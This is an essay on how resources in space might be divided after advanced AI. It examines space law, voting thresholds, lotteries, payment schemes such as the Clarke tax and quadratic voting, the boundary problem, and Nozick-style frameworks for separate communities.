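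Claims to resources can weaken over time even without a revolution. If a settlement company issues new shares every year, diluting a shareholder's stake by 0.1% each time, she would have 37% of her original stake after a thousand years and less than 0.005% after ten thousand. A claim on a particular galaxy wouldn't be diluted, but its owner would have to trust a long succession of governments to recognise it, including some that might think the original division was a crime.

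### What space law allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any nation to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Countries therefore can't legally divide the universe by each claiming a part. Some lawyers have argued that this leaves private people free to claim land in space. Most disagree, since a property title means little without a state to enforce it, and the treaty makes states responsible for what their citizens do there. A division that all countries made together might be legal, because it wouldn't be a national appropriation, but nobody has tested this.

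The treaty is less clear about material that someone removes. According to the Tony Blair Institute, several countries questioned a 2015 US law that lets US citizens own and sell resources they extract from space. The law also disclaims US sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation.

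It makes sense to distinguish digging up some lunar ice from annexing the Moon. But a superintelligence might be able to take Mercury apart completely, and if its owner could keep everything it extracted, they would have all of Mercury without having claimed it. On that scale, a right to extracted material settles several of the seven questions, because the claimants are whoever has the machines and each gets as much as they can dig up before the others arrive.

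The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and its members promise to set up an international system for managing them when mining is about to become feasible. That postponed nearly all the difficult questions. The Tony Blair Institute notes that people generally consider the agreement a failure because almost none of the leading space powers signed or ratified it.

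The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the deep seabed as common heritage. Under one of its methods for allocating mining sites, a company proposes an area and divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The International Seabed Authority reserves one part for developing countries or for its own mining operation, and the company can apply to mine the other. The company has good reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which part it will get. But this works only because countries had already agreed who owned the seabed, who would choose on everyone's behalf, and that the parts should have equal commercial value. Since the procedure only counts commercial value, it offers nothing to people who value an undisturbed ocean floor.

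Orbital positions around Earth are an example of a resource that can be claimed for free and then rented out. In the late 1980s Tonga, with about 100,000 people, applied for sixteen positions in the orbit where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. Other countries objected, but Tonga kept six and began looking for tenants. Some people saw this as profiteering from a common resource, though others could reply that rich countries had been taking the best positions for years without paying.

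### Changing the terms later

Founding rules that are hard to change could lock in the mistakes of the people who wrote them, as the nightwatchmen's code could. But if the rules are easy to change, a later majority could reduce what anyone's share is worth. Someone who fears losing her galaxy this way may rush to settle or arm it before the next vote.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends making major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless their members renew them. (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can.) Its model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.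 They had good reason to want to renegotiate, since the American company in charge began with about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements capped each member's share at 40%.

Intelsat's members could redistribute votes and ownership whenever they agreed to. Interim rules for dividing galaxies would be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. If the interim rules let Carl launch probes towards a thousand galaxies and the permanent rules give him only one, his probes will already have a head start towards the other 999. The interim rules could be temporary in practice only if they prohibited irreversible launches, or if every probe carried an enforcer that would accept the permanent rules. Even then, Carl might use the interim period to build up the industry and weapons he would need to reject a worse deal.

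If the division has an expiry date, the members must also decide what happens if they fail to agree on new terms. If the old division continues, anyone who likes it can block its replacement. If all the shares lapse, anyone who expects to win a scramble for the resources can refuse to renew them. The Outer Space Treaty has a similar weakness. Amendments bind only the countries that accept them, and any country can leave by giving one year's notice. Under the same exit rule, a member who disliked the division of the universe could give notice, spend the year building probes and launch them legally once the year was up.

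## Ways to decide what cannot be split

However the holders handle renewal, they will sometimes have to choose one answer for everybody, and some will dislike it. They could vote, draw lots, trade concessions, pay for what they want, or ask a superintelligence to choose. A procedure that works well for choosing where to build a shared telescope may be terrible for deciding whether to run an experiment that could destroy the universe.

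### How many people have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting thresholds in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows what the group will vote on or which side she will take. She expects two costs:

1. *Being overruled*: the group may make decisions that hurt her. This cost falls as the rule requires more people to agree. It reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then refuse anything that would hurt her.
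2. *Reaching a decision*: people spend time and effort getting one another to agree. This cost rises as the rule requires more of them to agree, and it rises very steeply near unanimity.

She should pick the threshold at which the two costs add up to the least.

Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why the second cost rises so steeply. Some towns let a landowner put a property to a new use unless 20% of the neighbouring owners object. If one neighbour demands a fortune for his consent, the landowner can ignore him and persuade someone else. If the town required everyone's consent, the landowner could not ignore anyone, so every neighbour could demand a fortune.

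At the opposite extreme, the rule lets any one person act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street and charge them to all the taxpayers. Residents would order far too many repairs. The same kind of rule applies when each holder of resources can run a dangerous experiment, so the holders are subject to the unilateralist's curse.

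The best threshold for agreement depends on the stakes. Let *s* be the fraction of holders who have to agree, and let *H* measure the stakes. Suppose a holder's average loss from being overruled is *H*(1 − *s*), and the effort of reaching a decision, in the same units, is 1/(1 − *s*). The sum of the two is lowest when 1 − *s* = 1/√*H*.

| Matter | Total cost if 50% must agree | Total cost if 90% must agree | Best threshold |
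|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (*H* = 4) | 4 | 10.4 | 50% |
| Grave (*H* = 100) | 52 | 20 | 90% |

Buchanan and Tullock therefore want different thresholds for different matters, with the strictest for decisions that could take away people's property or rights. They see nothing special about a simple majority, since 51% of voters is hardly better than 49%. *Leoni on Voting and the Market* includes a passage Leoni quoted from the economist Anthony Downs, who disagreed. Downs argued that if people can't wait until everyone agrees, the larger group should tell the smaller one what to do. A higher threshold, in his view, lets a minority block the majority, which gives each minority voter more weight. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* reports a proof by the political scientist Douglas Rae that simple majority is the best rule in symmetrical cases, roughly those where supporters stand to gain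 as much as opponents stand to lose.

Buchanan and Tullock admit that their argument has little relevance to a society with permanent, predictable blocs. Someone who expects to be on the winning side about half the time has good reason to look for a balanced rule. But Carl has no such reason if he already knows he will want to run experiments nobody else wants. He would prefer that each holder decide alone, and the others would prefer a rule that always stops him.

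### Bans, permissions and defaults

Many shared questions are not symmetrical. Suppose each opponent of a proposal would lose *L* if it passed, and each supporter would gain *G*. The proposal does more good than harm when the fraction of people in favour is greater than

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

If *L* and *G* are equal, the threshold is one half. Weitzman's threshold of three quarters for cooling the Earth assumes *L* is three times *G*. If a dangerous experiment would harm each opponent by 99 and benefit each supporter by 1, permission should require 99% of the votes.

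If the same experiment were put to a vote as a ban, each supporter of the ban would be spared a loss of 99 and each opponent would give up a gain of 1, so the ban should pass with just over 1% of the votes. But a low threshold would be wrong for many other bans. If banning an unpopular religion meant a loss of 19 for each believer and a gain of 1 for each neighbour, the ban should need 95%.

Constitutions often set a single threshold for any change, and the default can then matter more than the votes. Suppose changes need 90%, and 60 of 100 holders want to forbid the experiment. They have too few votes to ban it if it starts out legal, but if it starts out illegal, the other 40 have too few to legalise it. A veto is the power to keep the default, so it is very valuable, but only to someone who likes the default.

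Requiring unanimity doesn't avoid this. Rae (1975) argues that a universal right of consent is impossible. Ana may insist that nobody run the experiment without her consent, while Carl insists that nobody stop him without his. One of them will have to live with something they never agreed to, even if they postpone the decision, because Carl will either be running the experiment in the meantime or not.

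The holders could choose the default that is easier to undo, which here is a ban. This rule gives less guidance when waiting also does lasting damage, as with Earth's temperature.

### Drawing lots

A lottery gives small groups some influence without giving anyone a veto. In the simplest version, called random dictatorship, the holders draw one name and that person decides. Nobody has a reason to lie about what they want, because their answer matters only if their name is drawn.

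Suppose 100 people draw lots over a dangerous experiment that only Carl wants. The draw picks him with a probability of 1%, which may seem a fair reflection of his support. But if they hold a new draw every year, the other 99 have to win every time, and Carl has to win only once. The chance that he wins at least one of 100 draws is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the experiment has a 10% chance of destroying everything, one draw exposes everyone to a 0.1% risk, and a hundred draws to a risk of about 9.5%. The holders could forbid Carl from raising the same question twice, but he could propose a slightly different experiment each year. They could also keep dangerous options out of the lottery, but then they would need another way to decide which options are too dangerous.

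*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) points out that a lottery that is fair on average may still produce an unfair outcome. If Carl wins and the experiment goes wrong, the others' earlier 99% chance of stopping him doesn't help them.

Lotteries also miss compromises. Suppose half the holders want to build a telescope near Ana and half want it near Ben. Each side considers the other's site worthless, but both think a site in between is 90% as good as their own. The lottery never picks the site in between, because it is nobody's favourite, so each side gets on average only 50% of the value of its preferred site.

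### Trading across issues

People who have several decisions to make together can each get their way on some of them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, Alice wants Italian food for dinner and Bob wants Indian. If they are also going to see a film, Alice might choose the restaurant and Bob the film. The envy test doesn't help here, because Alice would be eating the same dinner if she swapped places with Bob. Conitzer and colleagues instead check whether each of *n* people gets at least their proportional share, which is 1/*n* of the satisfaction they would have if they decided everything themselves.

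Suppose 100 holders must settle ten separable issues, meaning that what a person wants on one doesn't depend on how the others are decided. Sixty want one answer on every issue, and forty want the opposite. Each issue a person wins is worth 1 to them. If the holders vote on each issue separately, the sixty win all ten and the forty win none.

One method in the paper chooses the outcome that makes the product of everyone's satisfaction as large as possible. If the majority wins *k* issues, the product is

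*k*⁶⁰ × (10 − *k*)⁴⁰

This is largest when *k* = 6, so the minority wins four issues. It would be zero if the minority won nothing.

Here, giving the minority four issues lowers the holders' total satisfaction from 600 under majority rule to 520 under the proportional rule. But the two sides may care about different issues. Suppose four of the issues are worth 2 each to the minority and the other six only a third each, while the majority still values all ten equally. The proportional rule then gives the minority its four favourites, and the total is 680, compared with 600 under majority rule.

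A simpler method is to put people in a random order and let each settle one issue. With ten issues, a minority of 40 percent gets four turns on average. But someone who slightly prefers one option has no reason to choose another that would please far more people, so everyone can end up with less than they could have had.

The forty do well under these methods because they agree. If each wanted something different and cared only about that, at most ten of them could get anything. For individuals, the paper's guarantees depend on the number of issues per person. Taking turns guarantees each person *m*/*n* turns, rounded down, where *m* is the number of issues and *n* the number of people, so with ten issues and 100 people each person is guaranteed zero turns.

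The product rule also rewards people for hiding what they like. If Ana is happy with a decision that will pass anyway, she can claim to hate it. The rule then treats her as worse off than she is and may give her more of the remaining decisions.

One irreversible issue can make a proportional outcome impossible. Suppose nine issues are worth 1 each to everyone, and the tenth, whether to permit a dangerous experiment, is worth 1,000. The sixty want to permit it, and the forty don't. The forty's proportional share would be about 404, but they get at least 1,000 if they win the tenth issue and at most 9 if they lose it. The product rule would permit the experiment and let the forty decide the other nine issues, which would be worthless to them if the experiment destroys everything.

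Since exact proportionality isn't always possible, Conitzer and colleagues also propose a weaker standard. An outcome meets it if each person would get a proportional share after changing the decision on one issue in their favour. An outcome in which the forty lost all ten issues would still pass, because reversing the decision on the experiment would give them their share. The standard allows one bad decision per person, which is reasonable for restaurants and films but not when a single decision can kill everyone.

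The paper also assumes that people settle all the issues at the same time. But holders would face new issues over many centuries, and a minority that gave way now would have to trust a later majority to give way in return.

### Paying according to how much you care

Another way to protect people from being overruled is to make those who benefit from a decision pay for it. Buchanan and Tullock suggest that such charges can partly replace high voting thresholds. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they suggest taxing the neighbours of a smoky factory to buy it a filter. Everyone can be better off, as when Ana pays Ben to close his mine, so the plan could win unanimous support.

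Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are considering a telescope that costs 60, and all three can use the results. It is worth 50 to Ana, 15 to Ben and 10 to Carl, or 75 in total. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 20, so Ben would lose 5 and Carl would lose 10. Ben and Carl therefore outvote Ana, and the group misses out on a gain of 15.

*Lindahl prices*, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, charge people in proportion to what they gain. Ana pays 40, Ben 12 and Carl 8. All three are now better off, so the vote is unanimous. If they were also choosing the size of the telescope, each would pay a personal price per unit equal to their own marginal benefit. They would then all want the same size, and that size would satisfy Samuelson's condition.

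The weakness is that the prices depend on what people report. If Ben claims the telescope is worth nothing to him, the reported total is still 60, so the others build it and he pays nothing. Ana could save 5 by claiming it is worth 35 to her. But if both understate its value like this, the total falls to 45 and nobody gets a telescope.

The *Clarke tax*, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, removes this reason to lie. The three split the cost equally and report their net gains or losses: +30 for Ana, −5 for Ben and −10 for Carl. The sum is positive, so they build the telescope. Anyone whose report changes the decision then pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others. Without Ana's report, the sum would be −15 and they would not build the telescope, so she pays 15. Ben could stop the project by claiming to lose more than 20, but he would then owe a tax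 of 20 to avoid a loss of 5.

Ben and Carl can manipulate the system by colluding. If each claims to lose 50, the group rejects the telescope, and neither pays any tax because the group would have rejected it even without his own report. The group also can't simply give Ana's tax of 15 to Ben and Carl, because they would then exaggerate their losses to raise it. If the money leaves the group instead, that loss cancels the telescope's entire net benefit.

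*Quadratic voting*, developed by the economist Glen Weyl, lets people buy votes at a rising price, with *v* votes costing *v*². Suppose all three believe that an extra vote has a one in five chance of changing the result. An extra vote is then worth 6 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 2 to Carl. Someone with *v* votes pays 2*v* per vote for slightly more, so Ana buys three votes, Ben half a vote and Carl one. Ana wins 3 to 1.5. They buy votes in proportion to how much they care, but only because they agree on how likely an extra vote is to change the result.

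| Procedure | Is the telescope built? | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs and a majority vote | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lindahl prices, with honest reports | Yes | +10 | +3 | +2 |
| Clarke tax | Yes | +15 | −5 | −10 |
| Quadratic voting, before sharing out the 10.25 spent on votes | Yes | +21 | −5.25 | −11 |

All three systems measure how much people care by what they will pay, which depends on how much they own. Suppose Carl has 1,000 and wants to run a dangerous experiment, while 99 other people have 1 each and would give all of it to stop him. Under the Clarke tax, Carl can bid 100, win, and pay a tax of 99. Quadratic voting protects the others better, because they can buy 99 votes between them, while Carl can buy fewer than 32 with all his money. He would need to spend about 9,800 to match their votes.

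But quadratic voting makes it very profitable to pretend to be several people. If Carl made 99 copies of himself and split his 1,000 among all 100 Carls, they could buy 316 votes. Ordinary collusion works the same way. Ana's three votes cost her 9, but three friends could buy one each for a total of 3. Quadratic voting therefore needs strict rules about who may vote.

The organisers could reduce the influence of wealth by giving everyone an equal budget of credits that they can spend only on votes. Someone who cares little about most issues could save credits for the few that matter to her. But if nearly everyone thinks the experiment matters more than everything else, they will all spend their whole budget on it and get the same number of votes, which makes it an ordinary majority vote.

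The table below compares the procedures when Carl is the only one of 100 holders who wants the experiment.

| Procedure | What holders provide | Does Carl run the experiment? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | A vote | No | The same minority can lose every time |
| Unanimity | Consent or refusal | Only if it is already legal | One person can block any change |
| Random dictator | A favourite option | 1% chance per draw | Small risks add up |
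| Taking turns across issues | One decision each | Only if Carl goes first, a 1% chance | One issue can outweigh all the others |
| Lindahl prices | A reported value | Only if he can compensate everyone else | People misreport |
| Clarke tax | A reported value | Only if he outbids everyone else | Wealth and collusion |
| Quadratic voting | Money or credits for votes | Only if he is vastly richer or has many allies | Copies and collusion |

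### Leaving the answer to AI

AI 2040 proposes that aligned AIs, which reliably want what people intend them to want, should work out most of the answers. *Introducing Plan A* describes how this might happen. Countries, companies or individuals give AIs their values, and the AIs resolve conflicts through economic bargaining that humans can't follow. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they let them take over what the essay calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents still make everyday decisions, but an AI refuses if one attempts a coup or tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason. Superintelligences later solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions.

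Buchanan and Tullock argue that handing over power like this would make sense if the common good were fairly easy to identify and everyone pursued it instead of their own interests. Dictatorship takes the least effort to reach a decision, because the dictator doesn't have to persuade anyone, so there would then be little reason to put up with slow and laborious democratic institutions. A superintelligence might be far better than any human ruler at finding the common good. But Buchanan and Tullock assume that people's interests differ, in which case even a very wise ruler has to put some people's interests ahead of others'.

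AI could help people decide without making the decisions itself. In the earlier example of a grave matter, the best threshold was 90%. If AI delegates cut the time and effort needed to reach a decision to a hundredth, the best threshold would rise to 99%, and far fewer people would be overruled. The time and effort might not fall that much, though, because people also hold out for a better deal, and a skilled delegate might hold out longer.

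AI could also settle disputes about facts, such as how likely an experiment is to destroy the universe. But people who agree on the odds may still want different limits on the risk, as with Carl's plan to double everyone's energy, and an AI couldn't choose between those limits just by learning more physics. If three holders would accept risks of up to 50%, 29% and 0.1%, it could set the limit at the average (about 26%), the median (29%), or the 0.1% that all three would accept.

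Forethought leaves open what combination of democracy, markets and wise AI advisers should decide how people use space. Its nightwatchmen could enforce the results of many systems.

If AIs bargain on people's behalf, the outcome may depend on who has the most power. A critic of AI Futures Project raises this objection to the agreement on AI development between the United States and China in the group's scenario. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American ones want to ban it. The two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. AI Futures Project expects nations to end up banning whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe.

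The critic argues that a rule like this doesn't constrain the powerful. An agreement should narrow what countries can bargain over, so that the result differs from what force would have produced. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is meant to do this. Under the deal in *AI 2040*, either country could also destroy the other's AI computers but would lose its own, so each would want to know how they would settle a disagreement before either did this.

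One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The author thinks even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, because countries could at least see how everyone trains AI. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make countries reluctant to sign. But the critic also thinks a definite procedure would be hard to agree on, since any rule acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and both might be unwilling to give other countries the deciding vote.

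AI Futures Project's *Plan A* recommends a plan and predicts what would happen after countries adopt it. This includes a prediction that a group dominated by powerful countries would make wise decisions, which one critic sees little reason to expect. Another commenter suspects that every plan to avoid concentrating power has a close variant that gives the power to whoever carries it out. Those people would prefer the variant and be in a position to choose it.

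Weighting by power leaves the powerful with less reason to walk away, but it gives the weak little they didn't already have. Suppose Carl can run his experiment whatever the others think. If his AI is loyal to him, it will use that in negotiations, and Ana's AI may have to advise her to pay him to stop. Making both AIs wiser wouldn't change this. The holders could instruct all the AIs to ignore threats and give everyone's interests equal weight, but they would need Carl to accept those instructions while he still had the power to refuse.

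## Whether division only moves the collective-choice problem

Before holders can vote, draw lots or bargain over a shared question, they must choose a procedure and decide who takes part. This suggests that division only moves the problem of collective choice, because people who no longer have to agree on how to live must still agree on how to divide the universe. More hopefully, division might shrink the problem, since a few basic rules are easier to agree on than a whole way of life. It could also make the problem worse by turning voters into owners whom nobody can govern.

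### Rules for choosing rules

Suppose everyone wants to divide the universe, but Ana favours equal shares and Carl favours shares in proportion to wealth. They could vote, with one vote per person, but Carl objects that this favours Ana and suggests one vote per dollar. They need another rule to choose between these two ways of voting, and they will disagree about that rule for the same reasons. Because each rule has to be chosen using an earlier one, they have no way to start.

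Division doesn't avoid this regress. Ana can decide alone what happens in her galaxy only because other people accept a rule that makes it hers. Choosing that rule also matters more than choosing most laws, because it determines who will make nearly every later decision.

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied where such a process might stop. They consider a group that votes on proposals and can also vote to change how many votes a proposal needs to pass. A rule is self-stable if a group using it would not vote to replace it. They argue that only self-stable arrangements will last.

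Imagine five holders who need a rule for banning dangerous experiments. Ana, Ben and Dina think two votes should be enough for a ban, while Carl and Eve think it should take three. Each of them likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose the same threshold applies to bans and to changes in the rule itself:

- If it is two, Carl and Eve have enough votes to raise it to three.
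- If it is three, Ana, Ben and Dina have enough votes to lower it to two.
- If it is one, four or five, all five holders want to change it.

No threshold is self-stable, so the holders keep switching between two and three. They can stop this by making the rule harder to change. If changes need four votes, Carl and Eve can't raise a threshold of two, and the other three can't lower a threshold of three. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable arrangement always exists in their model if groups can use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rule. Many groups have no self-stable arrangement if they use the same threshold for both.

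But the five holders now have two self-stable arrangements, and they will keep whichever they start with. Self-stability rules out some starting points, such as requiring all five votes for a ban, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining two they should choose. It also doesn't justify requiring four votes for changes. It describes where the regress may stop but gives someone who dislikes the stopping place no reason to accept it, just as a dictatorship passes a similar test if only the dictator can amend the constitution.

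The regress is less troubling because it doesn't make every division illegitimate. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, argue that a decision can be democratic even if the arrangements behind it were not democratically chosen. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue their case. If the people then deliberate and vote unanimously, their decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the monarch's rule. Similarly, a king's order is still monarchical even if his subjects once voted to have a king.

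This is a good answer to the charge that no founding rules could be legitimate. It helps less with choosing those rules, because the people who write them may be about to receive galaxies, whereas a departing monarch may have little to gain. A world government that owned every star would also need a rule for choosing its rules, so the regress is no reason to prefer common ownership. Division does, however, add the question of who gets what.

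### Who votes on who votes

The regress is closely related to what political theorists call the boundary problem. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) points out that a group can't begin by voting on who may vote, because it would first have to decide who votes on that question.

Suppose ten humans and fifteen digital minds have to decide whether digital minds can vote. All the digital minds and four of the humans are in favour. The proposal fails by six votes to four if only the humans vote, and passes by nineteen to six if everyone does. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, so the result depends on who organises the first vote.

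Goodin's solution is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. A government's fishing quota, for example, binds only its own fleet but also affects other countries' fishermen. But voters can't know who is actually affected until they have decided. If they let Carl create a billion minds, the decision affects those minds, which would otherwise never exist.

Goodin therefore considers giving a vote to anyone whom any possible outcome would affect. But almost anything could be on the agenda, so virtually everyone would need a vote on virtually everything. Since that is unworkable, Goodin suggests using international law to compensate outsiders for the effects of other people's decisions. A rival principle gives a vote to everyone subject to a law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, work out what they consider its most credible version and find that it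 has problems too.

Division makes the boundary problem easier in some cases. On Earth, Ana's neighbours might object that her forest would dry up their wells. If nothing she plants can reach Ben's planet, he has no claim to vote on the forest. But an experiment that could cause vacuum decay may affect everyone in the universe, including people who won't be born for a million years. Hunting is harder to classify. Ben gets a vote on Ana's hunting only if affected interests include distress as well as physical effects. The holders would have to settle that question before they knew who could vote on it.

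### A short list of rules

Suppose ten people must all accept a code, and each has an independent 95% chance of accepting any given rule. The chance that they all accept a code of three rules is about 21%. For a code of fifty rules, it is about 1 in 140 billion. So people who could never agree on the many rules of a shared way of life might still agree on the few rules they need to live apart.

Robert Nozick makes the best-known case for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to describe one society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and dozens of others, and doesn't believe such a society exists. His utopia is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities but can't impose their vision on anyone else.

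Nozick starts with an idealised version in which anyone can leave for any world they can imagine, provided its inhabitants can leave too. A tyrant couldn't keep his subjects, because they would all do better in the same world without him. But real communities can attack one another, moving is expensive, and some communities may hide the alternatives from their members. Nozick therefore thinks a central authority may have to protect the framework.

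Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians form one community and libertarians form another. People who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts at work. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, to keep the peace between the communities.

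The table compares the powers of the two authorities with the questions that holders of galaxies would still share.

| Shared question | Nozick's central authority | Alexander's UniGov |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | No special powers | Stops pollution that harms other communities |
| Weapons and rogue agents | Stops communities from invading or seizing others | Bans war and runs a joint military |
| Existential risk | Judges conflicts between communities | Stops activities that endanger other communities |
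| Creating minds | Protects beings with full rights, without saying which beings qualify | Regulates child-rearing and guarantees exit, but has no rule on copying minds |
| Goods nobody will fund alone | Leaves them to voluntary cooperation | Collects taxes, mainly for its own work |
| Founding rules | Leaves open who chooses and controls the authority | Gets them from the wizard |

UniGov also lets communities keep out unwanted media, and charges people extra tax if they use one community's schools and then move somewhere cheaper. Even so, its list of powers is far shorter than the laws of any modern country, so people have less to decide together. Someone who wants to live by strict religious rules can do so without persuading an atheist, and the atheist doesn't have to stop them.

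Some of the short rules still leave a lot to argue about, though. UniGov stops carbon emissions that threaten other communities, but somebody still has to decide how warm the planet should be. The parties who wanted between 0.5 and 3 degrees of cooling could all accept a rule against harmful externalities and disagree about the temperature as much as before.

Nozick and Alexander also disagree about what belongs on the list. Nozick would not make adults attend information programmes or wait before joining a new community, because he considers such requirements paternalistic. Alexander requires every child to take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to leave. Some parents may have moved to a remote island to avoid such a class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later held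 that a society may force people only to respect one another's negative rights. That would exclude a tax for moral public goods, though other people would regard such a tax as one of the main reasons to have shared rules.

Both frameworks rely on people's freedom to leave. Alexander concedes that few people use it. Americans can move to another state or try to move to Canada, but most stay where their friends, families and jobs are. He also notes that the real world lacks his story's empty islands. Space would provide empty places to settle, but someone who moved to another galaxy would probably never see her friends again. Nozick sees a related problem when a community changes after people have spent their lives there. He suggests that people sign a contract when they join, entitling them to compensation if the community later departs from the agreed terms.

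In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine many geographic levels of government, with fewer requirements at the widest levels. They expect this to work partly because most externalities are local. Driving, for example, endangers only the people on nearby roads. But a few non-local externalities can matter more than all the local ones together. In the example of the ten people, if each person has only a 50% chance of accepting one of the three rules, such as a limit on existential risk, the chance that they all accept the code falls from 21% to about 1 in 2,900. That rule lowers the chance of agreement as much as thirteen or fourteen of the easier rules would.

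### When owners are harder to govern

Dividing resources can also make it harder to agree on the few rules that must still be decided together. Each new self-governing holder is another person who could cause a catastrophe and whose consent the others may need.

Suppose a scientific instrument needs one detector in each of twenty star systems. If the systems have twenty owners, and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the project goes ahead 36% of the time. If two owners hold ten systems each, it goes ahead 90% of the time. Goldstein and Salib worry about such holdouts. They think medium-sized holdings usually work better than common ownership or very small shares, even if the first people to arrive keep what they find.

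This brings back the worry that an early lead in space could become permanent, but Goldstein and Salib reply that first owners often lose their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie once had enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource also gives other people a reason to invent substitutes.

Breakups and substitutes are less reassuring as protections against a monopoly on galaxies than against one on oil. A court broke up Standard Oil, and Goldstein and Salib count on democracies to do the same to future monopolies, but someone who owned a thousand galaxies might be stronger than any government that tried. Substitutes wouldn't help people who want as much matter and energy as possible.

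Goldstein and Salib point out that even owners with unlimited wants can gain from trade by specialising. One civilisation might improve propulsion while another learns to turn matter into better computers. Faster ships would reach some galaxies before they moved out of range, but so few are lost each century that better computers would probably matter more. Trade makes the owners richer but doesn't necessarily make any of them less dominant.

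Division can also change what rulers spend money on. Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, in which leaders buy the support they need as cheaply as possible. Suppose a ruler can spend 100 either on payments to her supporters or on a public project worth 1 to every citizen. If she needs ten supporters, each would get 10 and prefer the money, but if she needs a thousand, each would get only 0.1 and prefer the project. The owner of a private galaxy may need no supporters. Dividing the universe among large democracies could therefore produce more public goods than dividing it among individuals, although even a democracy has little reason to pay for benefits that go mostly to outsiders.

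None of this makes concentrated power safer. Forethought's advice to spread power widely still applies, as long as the holders can also act together.

### Rules before shares

People may find it easier to agree on shared rules before they know what they will own. Suppose a hundred claimants are about to draw lots for a hundred star systems. One system is ideal for a dangerous experiment that would bring its owner a benefit of 50 but do every claimant, including the owner, 1 in expected harm. Before the draw, a ban would spare each claimant that harm and take away a one in a hundred chance of 50, worth 0.5 on average, so they all gain by voting for it. After the draw, the system's owner would lose 49 from the ban, so she refuses. The other ninety-nine could compensate her by paying about 0.5 each, but free-riding would make the money hard to collect.

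Promises made before the division may also be hard to enforce later. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite, facing a possible revolution, promises to share its wealth. The poor expect it to break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the elite can't easily take the vote back. Carl might likewise accept a ban on dangerous experiments while he needs other people to approve his share, and ignore it once he has an army. The holders would need an enforcer in place before he got his galaxies, which is why Forethought wants a nightwatchman on the first probes. Nozick similarly thinks much of the framework must exist before particular utopias can be stable.

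If people settle the rules first, they lose years waiting and write the rules when they know least about life in space. Forethought lists early lock-in among the things that could stop later generations from building a very good future. Goldstein and Salib put great weight on the ability to correct mistakes. They argue that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Founding rules that nobody can amend would remove the ability to correct mistakes when people are most likely to make them.

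Some longtermists would solve this with a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out its values before it makes irreversible choices. Goldstein and Salib think the idea sounds liberal but could become illiberal in practice. Somebody would have to stop impatient people from settling space, perhaps for centuries, and might not want to give up that power. Anyone who benefited from the delay could also prolong it by objecting to every draft of the rules.

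The holders could reduce these burdens by settling only some rules in advance. A rule has to be settled before the division if a holder would have strong reasons to reject it after receiving a share and if breaking it would do irreparable damage. Limits on launches and on weapons that cross borders meet both conditions, but the terms for sharing an ordinary telescope don't, so they can wait. A power to tax is harder to classify because missing a year of funding may do little lasting harm, but holders who already own everything outright may never agree to pay.

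Even this order works only if people are still uncertain about their position. If Carl already owns the best laboratory, he gains nothing from pretending not to know. Rules that look stable beforehand may also change once everyone knows what they have. In the group of five, suppose Ana and Ben receive systems that are ideal for experiments. They may then join Carl and Eve in wanting a ban to require three votes, and four votes are enough to change the rule.

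### Four ways to measure what remains

How much dividing resources reduces the collective-choice problem depends on how people measure the problem. They could count the questions they must still decide together, add up the stakes, look at how deeply they disagree, or ask how many of the decisions they could later undo.

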